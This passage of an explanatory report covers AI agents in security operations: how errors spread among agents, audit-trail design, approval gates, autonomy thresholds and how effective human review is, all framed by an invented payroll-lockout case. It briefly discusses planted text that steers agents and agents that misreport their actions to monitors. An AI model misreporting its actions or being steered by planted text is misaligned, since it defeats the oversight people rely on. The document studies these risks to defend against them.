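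This method kept correctness within 5% of that of agents working in turn, while running 1.4 times as fast and using 1.15 times as many tokens. In 5% of trials, an agent running on a low-cost model misjudged whether a notification mattered. That error rate may be tolerable for case notes but is high for containment, so ordinary software should still check an account's state before an agent changes it.

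Before making a change, the software also saves what it needs to reverse it. For example, it would store a copy of the forwarding rule before deleting it. The software erases that copy once the agent's work is final, so a SOC that wants the rule as evidence has to save it elsewhere. Some actions, such as sending an email outside the company, cannot be reversed, so the software holds them until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

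Instructing agents to coordinate is easy, but Yang and colleagues consider the protection limited and brittle. They also note that an agent can adapt better if the software rejects a command with details of the conflict than if it returns only "retry". In the payroll case, the message "account re-enabled by analyst-03 at 02:32" would show the agent that it should stop, whereas after "retry" it might disable the account again.

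### How an early error becomes an accepted fact

Agents can also mislead one another without touching the same account. Suppose the triage agent checks an outdated copy of the leave calendar and writes "no leave found". The investigation agent rewrites this as "the clerk is not travelling", and the response agent reads that as "confirmed compromise". The case record holds three statements that appear to agree, but all rest on one check of an outdated calendar.

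According to Tsegai and colleagues, most systems that divide triage among agents use a shared, constantly updated context, where each agent reads what the others have written. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how an error spreads in six widely used frameworks for agent teams. The researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents came to rely on the notice. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on it, including in some set-ups with a reviewer or quality-assurance agent.

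Models tend to follow their own instructions more readily than a note from another agent, so planting the error in the instructions probably helped it spread. How far it spread also depended on which agent it was planted in. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached all the agents. When Xie and colleagues planted it in one of the workers, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

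Their model of this process gives the probability that an agent adopts a false claim in one round as

1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)…

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the probabilities that each agent it reads from has already adopted the claim, and β is the chance that an agent that has adopted it passes it on. The fitted β was 0.37 for teams in which all agents read one another's messages, so an agent that reads from one such agent has a 37% chance of adopting the claim. The chance is 60% if it reads from two and 75% if it reads from three.

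The formula treats each message as a separate chance to persuade, even if all the messages go back to one source. In the payroll case, the second and third notes add no evidence about the clerk's whereabouts, but they make the next agent more likely to believe the first note.

Later corrections leave more to clean up. When Xie and colleagues intervened at step 2, the team had produced an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. Removing the agent that introduced an error may not stop the error from spreading. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents could go on relaying false evidence after its source had left. Adding agents without first-hand evidence made the team less likely to agree on the false answer, but left it uncertain rather than correct.

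### Whether more agents catch the mistake

A central coordinator that checks the agents' work can reduce the spread of errors. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations. Independent agents whose results nobody checked amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. These figures describe errors in the agents' working records, so they don't mean that final answers were 17 times as likely to be wrong.

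The result fits Xie and colleagues' finding that a coordinator can stop its workers' errors by checking their work, but its own errors spread to all the agents. The payroll SOC should therefore verify the facts its coordinating agent sends, especially when they lead to containment.

Discussion between agents adds less than it seems to. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave false passages to non-deceptive agents. They tested three models on questions of common sense, general knowledge and moral judgement. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages typically lowered it by at most 6 points.

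Three agents then debated, one of them misinformed. Debate was never significantly better than a majority vote among three agents that did not talk to one another, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. Two informed agents can outvote the third, but in a debate the third may persuade them. When two or three agents had read the false passage, debate helped, scoring up to 24 points higher than a vote without discussion when the debaters then voted on the answer.

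A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points when agents voted, and it did not significantly lower scores when the information was true. A SOC could easily add such a warning to every note that one agent passes to another, but the warning wouldn't identify which note is wrong.

Becker and colleagues also cite a digital forensics test by Trivedi (2026). The test gave models an examiner's interpretation of file timestamps that relied on an unsupported claim about Windows 10. Most of the models confirmed the interpretation, although they had the relevant knowledge to dispute it. An investigation agent could similarly approve a colleague's conclusion without checking the evidence for it.

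### When agents follow the majority

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether a model gives up its own answer when others agree on a wrong one. They gave 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models questions with one correct answer, along with answers attributed to seven participants. In some trials, they also labelled the participants as members of the model's own group or of another group. The labels distinguished AI from humans, the model's own family from a different one, or simply "Blue" from "Green".

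| Situation | Wrong answer adopted |
|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% |
| No group labels, model reasons step by step | 6.7% |
| Majority from the model's own group | 16.7% |
| Majority from another group | 7.6% |
| Majority from the model's own group, one correct participant from another group | 21.4% |
| Majority from another group, one correct participant from the model's own group | 5.2% |

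The 21.4% result is the most worrying for mixed teams, because a correct answer from an outsider made models more likely to follow their own group's mistake. If two agents from one vendor agree that the payroll alert is harmless, an objection from another vendor's agent might strengthen their agreement.

When the models reasoned step by step, group labels had little effect. Many SOC agents work this way, so 6.7% is probably the more relevant figure, although it comes from multiple-choice questions without tools or log searches. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, adopted the wrong answer in 40.8% of trials without group labels, while no other model exceeded 16.9%.

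A SOC can reduce this pressure by having each agent record its verdict before it sees the others'. It can also separate first-hand evidence from repetition in the case record, as *When Truth Is Distributed* recommends. "No leave found" would appear once, with the date of the calendar copy, and later notes would refer to it without counting as further evidence.

Xie and colleagues built software that checks the messages agents send each other. It splits each message into individual claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and blocks any that contradict the confirmed ones. Depending on its settings, it checks uncertain claims against outside evidence or passes them on with a warning. In tests with planted errors, the software kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Investigators can also use its records to find where a false claim entered and which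 agents relied on it.

### What an audit trail needs

An audit trail is a record that lets someone reconstruct what was done, who did it and why. For an agent, it needs more than the account name and time in a usual log entry.

| What to record | Payroll example | What an investigator cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting identity | Response agent | Which agent sent the command |
| Who delegated | Analyst-03, through the investigation agent | Whose authority the agent used |
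| Model and instruction versions | The model's exact release and instruction set 14 | Whether a recent update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Evidence read | Sign-in records and the leave calendar as of the previous morning | Whether the agent had outdated facts |
| Exact tool call | Disable `payroll-clerk-07` | Whether the agent named the wrong target |
| Result | Success, confirmed by a second lookup | Whether the change took effect |
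| Approval | Who approved which action and when, or "none required" | Whether a person saw the action first |
| Linking identifier | `case-0214-call-31` in every system | Which entries belong together |

The linking identifier is the hardest to maintain, because one action passes through several products. The response agent's software logs the request, the MCP server logs the call, and the identity system logs the change. If the MCP server uses its own credential, the identity system may record only that server's name. An investigator can then match the entries only by time, which is unreliable when several agents act within the same second or the systems' clocks differ.

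OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, links the steps of an operation with a shared trace identifier. Its conventions for generative AI give vendors a common format, with fields for the agent, the model and the tool call. A SOC still has to check that its products pass on the identifier and that the log also covers delegations and approvals.

The software around the model should record the evidence, because an agent's own summary may leave out a search or misreport its result. Log storage deletes old entries, so a link to a sign-in record may be useless six months later. Copying every record into the audit trail would preserve the evidence but spread private data. For the clerk's mail, the SOC could instead store message identifiers and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that reveals later changes. The messages would stay under the mail system's normal access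 rules.

The audit trail should also record commands that software refused. A blocked attempt to disable the finance director's account changes nothing, but it may be the first sign that someone is manipulating the agent.

### The disabled account in three logs

How much an investigator can learn depends largely on the credential behind the command. If the response agent borrows the analyst's login, the identity system's entry might look like this:

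```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T02:25:41Z",
  "actor": "analyst-03",
  "action": "disable_account",
  "target": "payroll-clerk-07",
  "result": "success"
}
```

With an account that all three agents share, only the actor changes:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T02:25:41Z",
  "actor": "soc-agents",
  "action": "disable_account",
  "target": "payroll-clerk-07",
  "result": "success"
}
```

With a separate identity and a delegated token, a product that supports these fields can record more:

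```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T02:25:41Z",
  "actor": "response-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "analyst-03",
  "requested_through": "investigation-agent",
  "action": "disable_account",
  "target": "payroll-clerk-07",
  "call_id": "case-0214-call-31",
  "result": "success"
}
```

| Question | Borrowed login | Shared account | Separate identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person or an agent send the command? | Unknown | Probably an agent | The response agent's credential sent it |
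| Which agent was it? | Unknown | One of three | The response agent |
| Who asked for it? | Unknown | Unknown | Analyst-03, through the investigation agent |
| Where are the evidence and approval? | The investigator has to search by time | The investigator has to search by time | Under the call identifier |

If the clerk complains, the first log misleadingly suggests that the analyst disabled the account by hand. A network address might show that the command came from the agent's server, but not if the agent runs on the analyst's laptop. With the shared account, the log shows that the analyst didn't type the command, but the investigator has to compare three agents' logs, and a thief with a copied key would leave the same entry.

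Even the third entry shows only which credentials were used, so an intruder who controlled the response agent's software could produce the same entry. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe this problem in a hypothetical case where an attacker acts through a trusted purchasing agent and the legitimate-looking logs delay detection.

Many organisations would have one of the two weaker logs for at least some of their agents, since shared accounts and borrowed logins were both common in Baron's survey. The survey doesn't directly measure how often investigators fail to trace an action.

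### Why a complete log may not explain an action

An investigator may know which agent disabled the account but not why. The six agencies point out that agents can respond differently to identical prompts, because models choose their words partly at random and their context varies. If the investigator replays the payroll case 20 times from the saved inputs and the agent disables the account in 7 runs, the results show that it could easily have left the account active, but not why it disabled the account in the original run.

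Agents can also process far more text than anyone could review. At CORTEX's rate of token use, a SOC that handled 3,000 alerts a day would process about 71 million tokens daily. According to the six agencies, much of what agent systems log is repetitive or loosely structured, which makes the important entries hard to find.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, trained models to give their reasons in three to five short points. They created the training examples by cutting explanations of 10 to 15 steps down to the steps that most affected a model's prediction. They describe the saving once as a 68% reduction in tokens and once as using 68% of the tokens, so its size is unclear.

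Short explanations are easier to review, but they can leave out details that matter later, such as a search that failed. A SOC could show analysts the short version while software separately stores every tool call and result.

The reasons an agent gives may also differ from what caused its action. A model writes its explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation covers every influence. Soffer and colleagues found that when models answered without written reasoning, a meaningless "Blue" or "Green" label on the other participants changed the rate of wrong answers from 16.4% to 4.2%. Reading a single answer would not have revealed this effect.

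An investigator can test a suspected cause by changing one input and replaying the case many times, using recorded tool results so that the replays don't affect real accounts. If the response agent disables the account in 18 of 20 runs with the triage agent's note and in 2 of 20 without it, the note probably influenced the decision, even if the agent gave a different reason. The replays need the model version that handled the original case, but if the SOC rents its model, the provider may have withdrawn that version.

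### What the six agencies recommend for logs

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend unified audit logs that cover all exchanges between agents. In the payroll case, the log would contain the triage agent's note about the calendar and the time the response agent received it. The agencies also want logs to record, in a form people can read, which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved.

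One recommendation is to isolate agents in environments with no write access to logs. The software that carries out their tool calls can write the log entries instead. The shared case record cannot also serve as the audit trail, because agents need to write their findings there. A manipulated agent could add a false note to the case, but it could not alter the separate log of its own calls.

The system should hold any agent's request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. The agencies also suggest several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs and flag differences between an agent's stated plans and its actions. This could catch an agent that reports "laptop isolated" when the EDR has recorded no isolation.

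NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61 Revision 3 (April 2025), is organised around the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. These include recording the actions responders take during an investigation and preserving the integrity and origin of those records. The guide leaves the log format to each organisation. An agent's searches and containment actions are part of the investigation, so a SOC has good reason to record them to the same standard as an analyst's.

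### Who answers for a wrong action

An agent is not a legal person, so responsibility for a wrongful lockout falls on people and companies. Their contracts and national law determine how they share it. The employer usually has to deal with the clerk and any staff who are paid late, because it decided to let an agent disable accounts. It may then try to recover its losses from the firm that runs its SOC or from the agent's vendor.

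A managed provider is most exposed to liability if its agent did something the customer had not authorised, such as disabling an account when the contract allowed it only to revoke sessions. A vendor is most exposed if its product did not work as described. Software contracts often cap what a vendor has to pay, so the employer may bear most of the loss even when the vendor was at fault.

The six agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. In the payroll case, this means naming the person who decides which accounts the response agent may disable. The on-call analyst should not become responsible for that decision just because their login appears in the log.

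The audit trail can help settle a dispute. If the leave calendar was out of date because the employer's systems had stopped updating it, the record of the evidence will indicate that the employer was responsible. If the provider had told the agent to act without waiting for a phone call to the clerk, the investigator will find that in the version of the instructions the agent was using. If the agent's behaviour changed after the vendor replaced the model overnight, the investigator needs to know which model version was running.

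The law does not always require these records. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. High-risk uses include safety components in critical digital infrastructure. However, recital 55, which guides interpretation but is not binding, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An agent that only triages and contains attacks therefore probably falls outside this category. An agent that also monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour at work could fall under the Act's separate category for employment.

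The vendor may hold the only record of the agent's instructions and model version, and the managed provider may hold the tool-call log. Employers therefore need to secure these records by contract. The contract can require both companies to keep the records for a fixed period, hand them over after an incident, and give notice before changing the model or its instructions.

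## Which actions wait for a person's approval

An audit trail can show who locked the payroll clerk out, but only after the lockout. A SOC can prevent some of these mistakes by making an agent wait for a person's approval before it acts. But waiting gives a real intruder more time, so the SOC has to decide for each kind of action whether the delay is worth it.

### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

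A person can control an agent's action before it happens, while it is under way, or afterwards. Suppose that at 02:25 the response agent proposes to disable the clerk's account.

- **Approval:** The command waits at an approval gate, and the software sends it only if the analyst permits it.
- **Interruption:** The agent announces that it will disable the account in two minutes, and does so unless the analyst stops it.
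- **Review:** The agent disables the account at once. The analyst checks the decision later and reverses it if it was wrong.

In practice, the three arrangements differ mainly in what happens when nobody answers. If the analyst misses a message overnight, the approval gate leaves the account open to an attacker, while the other two arrangements may lock out a legitimate user until morning.

Analysts also need a delay to interrupt an action. An identity system can disable an account in about a second, so without the two-minute warning the analyst could only review the action afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend all three forms of control, but they warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

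These arrangements are usually called "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop". People use these terms differently, so a buyer learns more by asking what the product does if nobody replies to an approval request for ten minutes.

### Five levels of autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes an autonomy scale for SOCs modelled on the levels of automation for road vehicles. Each level has an approximate score, A.

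| Level | What the system may do | A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; analysts do all the work by hand | about 0 |
| 1 | Rank alerts and recommend actions, which analysts approve | 0.2–0.4 |
| 2 | Run routine steps and prepare containment, but wait for approval of critical actions | 0.4–0.6 |
| 3 | Contain low-risk incidents alone and pass unclear or critical ones to an analyst, who can override it | 0.7–0.8 |
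| 4 | Handle whole incidents, including recovery, while people set policy and audit | 0.9–1.0 |

Level 2 depends on approval, yet Mohsin and colleagues also list it under "human on the loop", so the labels are used loosely even within one paper.

Their formula for the score, with K for the task's complexity, is

A = 1 − (aK + bR)(1 − T).

R is the task's risk and T is the analysts' trust in the system. All three run from 0 to 1, and the weights a and b set how much complexity and risk count. Trust is a weighted average of how well the system explains its output, how well it has performed so far, and how certain it is. A task therefore moves up the scale as the system builds a good record, and down when the task is harder or riskier.

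At full trust, the formula gives A = 1 for every task, which is a flaw that matters for containment. In an invented example, isolating the payroll server has a complexity of 0.6 and a risk of 1, and each weight is 0.5. A new agent with a trust score of 0.2 gets A = 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, which is Level 1. Once its trust score reaches 0.9, A rises to 0.92, which is Level 4, although the server is just as critical.

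The formula proposed by Mohsin and colleagues could let an agent isolate the payroll server without approval because it has sorted phishing emails well. They probably don't intend this, because their text keeps service shutdowns and company-wide containment under human oversight. A SOC that uses the formula therefore needs a separate limit on autonomy for its most damaging actions.

The formula also has no term for the harm caused by delay. Higher risk always lowers the score, even when most of the risk comes from waiting.

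### What the CyberAlly trial tested

Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with CyberAlly, an assistant built on a fine-tuned OpenAI model. It worked alongside the defenders in cyber exercises on a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. The attackers tried to falsify the depth readings that guide ships, disrupt a conveyor belt for iron ore, and derail an autonomous train. CyberAlly ranked alerts, gathered evidence, opened tickets and proposed responses in a chat channel.

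Mohsin and colleagues report that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigations took one hour instead of three, and the average response time dropped from eight hours to 90 minutes. However, they describe no comparison team that defended the port without CyberAlly, so some of the improvement may come from the defenders getting more practice.

It is also unclear how much CyberAlly did alone. The paper describes the set-up as Level 2, with approval for major actions, but elsewhere reports conditional Level 3 for low-risk tasks and, in one passage, "partial or even full autonomy" for isolating machines. Analysts reversed some "unintended blocks", but the paper does not report how many there were or what harm they would have done if left in place. A SOC would need to know both to decide whether to remove an approval gate.

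The project's exercises were also generously staffed, with ten defenders against four attackers, so someone was usually available to approve an action. The payroll SOC has one analyst, who was asleep when the alert arrived. The trial therefore provides some evidence that an assistant can speed up a well-staffed team, but very little about containment that nobody checks first.

### When acting at once costs less than waiting

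A simple calculation can supply the missing estimate of the harm from delay. Let p be the probability that the alert is a real attack, L the loss caused by waiting for a person, and C the loss caused by wrongful containment. The calculation assumes for now that the person, once reached, decides correctly.

If the agent acts at once, the containment is wrongful only when there is no attack, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it waits, the delay does harm only when the attack is real, so the expected cost is pL. Acting at once is cheaper when

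(1 − p)C < pL.

Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + L), so the agent should act when

p > C / (C + L).

Here is the rule applied to two actions in the payroll case. All the dollar amounts are invented.

| | Lock the clerk's account | Isolate the payroll server on pay day |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongful containment, C | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss caused by waiting, L | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Threshold, C / (C + L) | about 4% | 80% |
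| Expected cost of acting at once if p is 30% | $1,400 | $140,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting if p is 30% | $15,000 | $15,000 |

At the same 30% probability, the agent should lock the clerk's account immediately but leave the server alone until the analyst has checked it. A single setting such as "act when confidence exceeds 70%" would wrongly leave the account open at 30% and cut off the server at 75%.

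L covers only the damage done during the wait, so it depends on how quickly someone answers. If the analyst usually replies within five minutes, and a thief could do $2,000 of harm in that time, the threshold for locking the account rises from 4% to 50%. A SOC with an alert night shift therefore needs autonomous containment less than one whose analyst may not wake until eight.

The action may also prevent only part of the loss. For example, disabling the account might leave the forwarding rule running. If the action prevents a share s of the loss, the threshold becomes C / (C + sL). If it prevented only a fifth of the $50,000 loss, the threshold would rise to about 17%.

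### Where the rule goes wrong

**The agent's probability estimate may be wrong.** An agent is well calibrated if about 30% of the alerts it rates at 30% turn out to be attacks. Language models are not guaranteed to be well calibrated. AIDA's Strategist, for instance, classified a harmless mail login as an attack with 95% confidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that training tends to reward models for plausible answers rather than for recognising gaps in their knowledge.

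Poor calibration matters most when the threshold is high. Suppose the agent reports 90% when the true figure is 40%. Locking the clerk's account is still right, because 40% is far above the 4% threshold. But the agent would also isolate the server, which has an expected cost of $120,000, compared with $20,000 for waiting. A SOC can check the agent's calibration by comparing its past estimates with how those cases turned out, although rare alerts will provide few cases to compare.

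**C and L are rough estimates, and the threshold depends on their ratio.** If waiting would cost $10,000 instead of $50,000, the clerk's threshold rises from 4% to 17%. If an intruder is about to encrypt the payroll server and a delay could cost $2 million, the server's threshold falls from 80% to 9%. The same action on the same machine can therefore need approval for one kind of alert and not for another.

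People should set these amounts before an incident. If the agent estimated them during one, anyone who could plant text in the logs might influence the threshold as well as the probability.

Mistaken locks that each do little harm can add up over many alerts. In the earlier calculation for a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, AIDA escalated 127, of which about ten were real attacks. That makes p about 8%, which is above the clerk's threshold. If each escalated alert concerned a different account with the same costs as the clerk's, the rule would lock 127 accounts a day, about 117 of them by mistake.

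On the invented figures, this is the right decision, because the 117 wrongful lockouts cost $234,000 and prompt containment saves about $485,000. But a help desk that can restore 20 accounts a day would soon have a long queue, which would make each lockout more expensive. At $5,000 each, the wrongful lockouts would cost $585,000, and the threshold would be 9%, just above p. The SOC should therefore cap lockouts per hour and send any beyond the cap to a person for approval.

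**An attacker may want the shutdown.** Someone who wants to disrupt pay day could get the SOC to disconnect the payroll server by making a noisy but harmless attempt on it, or by planting text like the instructions that misled agents in Barnes's tests. The agent would be right that an attack was under way, but isolating the server would cause the damage the attacker wanted.

This is the case where s is 0 in the formula, so the threshold is 100% and no level of confidence justifies the action. The agent cannot easily tell when this is so, and for actions that an outsider might want to provoke, the SOC should therefore require either approval or evidence that an outsider cannot fake.

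### How fast attacks move

People who want to remove approval gates argue that attacks now do too much damage during the wait, which means that L in the rule has grown. In November, Columbus gathered the newest figures in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (2026). The best-known measure, "breakout time", is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another.

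| What was timed | Time | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average breakout in criminal attacks, 2025 | 29 minutes | Covers only incidents where CrowdStrike saw the intruder move between machines |
| Fastest breakout, 2025 | 27 seconds | One case, which CrowdStrike did not attribute to AI |
| An AI agent's change of tactics after a block | 29 seconds | One intrusion, at a healthcare organisation in Argentina |
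| That agent's theft of five password hashes after the change | 17 minutes | The same intrusion |
| An AI agent's complete attack on an Amazon decoy system | 12 minutes 42 seconds | A decoy exists to let attackers in |
| First access to data theft, Palo Alto Networks | 72 minutes | The fastest cases only |

The breakout figures come from CrowdStrike (2026), which sells detection and response products. Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA* (2026) explains the limits of these figures. CrowdStrike's average breakout time was 48 minutes a year earlier and 1 hour 58 minutes in its 2018 report.

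An approval delay also lets an attacking AI agent do far more than a human attacker could. According to a CrowdStrike executive whom Columbus interviewed, human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. At those rates, an AI agent could issue about 125 commands during a five-minute wait, and a person perhaps three or four. CrowdStrike used to aim to detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten and fix it within sixty, but the executive now considers that target more or less obsolete.

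These are mostly vendors' figures, and several describe single cases. Four groups that used AI agents had each left their tools in openly accessible directories, which is how CrowdStrike traced them. The sample therefore consists of careless attackers, and more careful ones could be faster or slower.

The clearest evidence from defenders is an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run organisation that finds and reports security flaws. In September 2026, attackers broke into its ticketing system, and AI agents ran the rest of the attack. Columbus reports that the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to begin responding, and another nine hours to contain it. Volunteers had to assemble in person, which a company's SOC would not normally need to do. Even so, almost all the delay came after detection. Permission to isolate the ticketing server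 automatically might have saved most of a day, but having one person on call with the authority to disconnect it might have saved as much.

Faster attacks do not necessarily call for an AI defender. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2026* says that AI has cut some steps after a break-in from days to minutes, but that the methods are not new (as cited in Coker, 2026). Microsoft urges defenders to invest in AI, which it sells, but it also blames accounts that permanently hold more access than they need. Reducing that access lowers L without risking wrongful containment. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* notes that many of these attacks still succeed through basic security gaps.

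In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), MalwareTech, who stopped the worldwide spread of the WannaCry worm in 2017, rejects both the claim that AI has brought attacks at "machine speed" and the claim that only AI can stop them, since worms spread automatically long before today's agents existed. His second point is more useful for a SOC, where a fixed playbook can revoke a session within seconds. An agent is needed only for alerts that the playbook doesn't cover, which are also where the agent's judgement is hardest to test.

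### The dispute over autonomous containment

In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues for letting AI detect and remediate threats at machine speed. He is chief executive of Sevii, which sells autonomous defence. In a column for SC Media, he called for systems that people guide but that defend "without a human in the loop". In *The Defender's Dilemma*, he also urges businesses that pay for managed detection to consider AI products that can replace the people who read their alerts.

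Another vendor, Holocron Security, argues more specifically in BizTechReports' *Machine-Speed Cyber Warfare Forces Shift Beyond Human-in-the-Loop Security Models* (2026) that many SOCs use AI to rank alerts and speed up their workflows but still require a person to approve the action, and that waiting for this approval cancels much of the benefit. This is correct for an attack that spreads in 27 seconds, because no approver could stop it in time. The argument is less convincing for an attack that takes 29 minutes, since an analyst who is awake can respond well within that time.

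Attack speed affects only L, not the accuracy of the agent's probability estimate or the harm a mistake would do. All four models in Barnes's simulations often took containment action against something harmless. If an agent reacts in two seconds but disconnects the wrong server, it causes an outage on top of the attack.

Petrillo (2026), in *AI in the SOC*, makes the case for augmentation, in which AI supports analysts and people remain accountable for decisions. He is vice-president of product at BlueVoyant, which sells managed security services with human analysts, so his employer would lose business if companies stopped paying for such staff. His main objections are:

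- **Poor data:** A firewall update can break the software that reads the firewall's logs, and months of records may be missing before anyone notices. An agent cannot repair that gap alone.
- **Missing context:** Information is scattered across tools, and ambiguous signals often need a person who knows the business.
- **Accountability:** Security leaders are unlikely to deploy a system that acts without clear oversight, because someone has to answer for the result.

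Durbin (2026), in *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, is also very sceptical of products that promise to fix security problems by themselves. He writes for the Information Security Forum, a membership organisation that provides research and advice to security teams and has a less direct commercial interest than a vendor.

Petrillo's objections matter more for some actions than for others. Missing logs make p unreliable, but a person reading the same incomplete logs at 02:30 may do no better unless they can reach the clerk. Missing context mainly affects C because an agent may not know that today is pay day, but the SOC can give the gateway a list of critical machines and dates. The person who sets the rule can be accountable for the actions it permits without approving each one.

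When nobody is watching and a mistaken action would do little harm, the advocates of autonomy therefore have the stronger case. Petrillo's objections are decisive for the payroll server, where a mistake would do serious harm and the threshold leaves little room for error in the estimate.

### Whether reversible containment counts as low-risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than what either camp recommends. They say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. In their guidance, high-impact actions always need a person's approval beforehand, and they advise extra checkpoints wherever an error could have serious consequences. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents, but this helps less if those agents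 all rely on the same outdated information, such as an old leave calendar.

Read literally, the advice would rule out most response agents, since an identity system is sensitive by any normal standard. But the agencies also tell organisations to classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, which allows finer distinctions. Revoking one ordinary employee's sessions has a small impact, and the employee only has to sign in again, so an organisation could reasonably classify it as low-risk.

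An action is low-risk only if the SOC can undo its consequences as well as the setting it changed, and if someone will notice a mistake soon enough to do so. For example, an analyst can reconnect an isolated payroll server in minutes, but that won't restore the payments that failed while it was offline.

The agencies recommend that agents stop and escalate to a person when they are uncertain. This is a safe default for an agent that deletes files, because nothing happens while it waits. It works badly for containment, because stopping leaves a possible intruder in the mailbox. A better default for a response agent is to take the least disruptive containment action available and call the analyst at the same time.

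The threshold rule can also conflict with the requirement that people decide when approval is needed. If the agent estimates p and compares it with the threshold, it is in effect deciding whether to ask for approval. To avoid this, operators can set the thresholds and have ordinary software make the comparison. The software can estimate p as the share of past alerts from the same detection rule that turned out to be attacks, instead of using the model's stated confidence.

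For the payroll SOC, a policy along these lines might be:

| Action | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one ordinary user's sessions | Act at once, review in the morning | A mistake costs the user a few minutes |
| Disable one ordinary account | Act at once up to an hourly cap, but only on alerts that are hard to fake, and ring the analyst | Waiting costs much more than a mistake |
| Isolate one employee's laptop | Announce, then act after two minutes unless the analyst objects | The analyst may know that the user is in the middle of urgent work |
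| Disable an administrator's or director's account | Wait for approval | A mistake affects many people, and an attacker may want it |
| Isolate the payroll server | Wait for approval, and ring a second person if the first does not answer | A mistake on pay day costs more than the usual delay |

If neither person answers, the server stays connected, because in the invented figures wrongly isolating it costs four times as much as the delay. Operators could make an exception for an alert that reliably indicates someone is encrypting the server's files, since waiting would then cost far more.

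## Whether human review catches an agent's mistakes

The rule for choosing which actions wait for approval assumed that the analyst, once reached, decides correctly. In practice an analyst will approve some of the agent's mistakes, and in those cases the SOC has paid for the delay and still suffers the harm. If an agent makes N requests, a share e of them are wrong, and the reviewer misses a share m of the wrong ones, then

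N × e × m

wrong actions still go ahead.

### What review removes and how much work it takes

An analyst who spends two minutes on each approval request can review 240 in an eight-hour shift. If 10% of those requests are wrong and the analyst misses a quarter of the wrong ones, the analyst approves 6 of the 24. If the agent sends 480 requests instead, the analyst has only one minute for each. If the analyst then misses half of the 48 wrong requests, 24 are approved, four times as many as before. These error and miss rates are invented, but analysts' time is limited in any SOC.

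Analysts also refuse some correct requests. If they refuse 5% of the 216 correct requests in the first example, about 11 intruders keep their access for longer. An approval gate covers only what the agent asks to do. If the agent wrongly closes an alert, it makes no request, so somebody has to check closed alerts separately.

A SOC can easily count how often its analysts approve, but that figure alone doesn't reveal m. Suppose that 5% of requests are wrong and analysts approve 97%. In 1,000 requests, 50 are wrong and analysts refuse 30. Even if every refusal is correct, 20 of the 50 mistakes pass. With a for the approval rate,

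m ≥ 1 − (1 − a) / e,

which gives at least 40% here. The same 97% would be no cause for concern if only 1% of requests were wrong. The SOC therefore needs an estimate of e from some source other than its own approvals.

### What analysts changed in an agent's reports

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*) built an agent for a university's SOC and recorded what analysts did with its work. The agent, called the Companion, could search but not change anything. It investigated each ticket and drafted the closing report, with a verdict and a recommendation. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets they chose themselves.

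| Part of the draft that survived in the analyst's report | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 (91%) |
| The verdict | 72 (67%) |
| The recommendation | 74 (69%) |

The analysts did not approve every verdict, but when they changed one, they nearly always made the case less serious. Of the 40 tickets that the Companion called uncertain, they closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those 26 concerned a kind of network tunnel that usually looks suspicious but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. In all seven direct conflicts, the Companion had called the activity malicious and the analyst called it benign. The Companion was clearly wrong in one of the seven, and the other six were judgement calls.

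The published counts also imply that analysts kept the verdict on all 38 tickets that the Companion called benign. Any attack it missed was probably among them. The Companion may have been right all 38 times, or its errors may have gone unnoticed. The study cannot establish which, because nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy.

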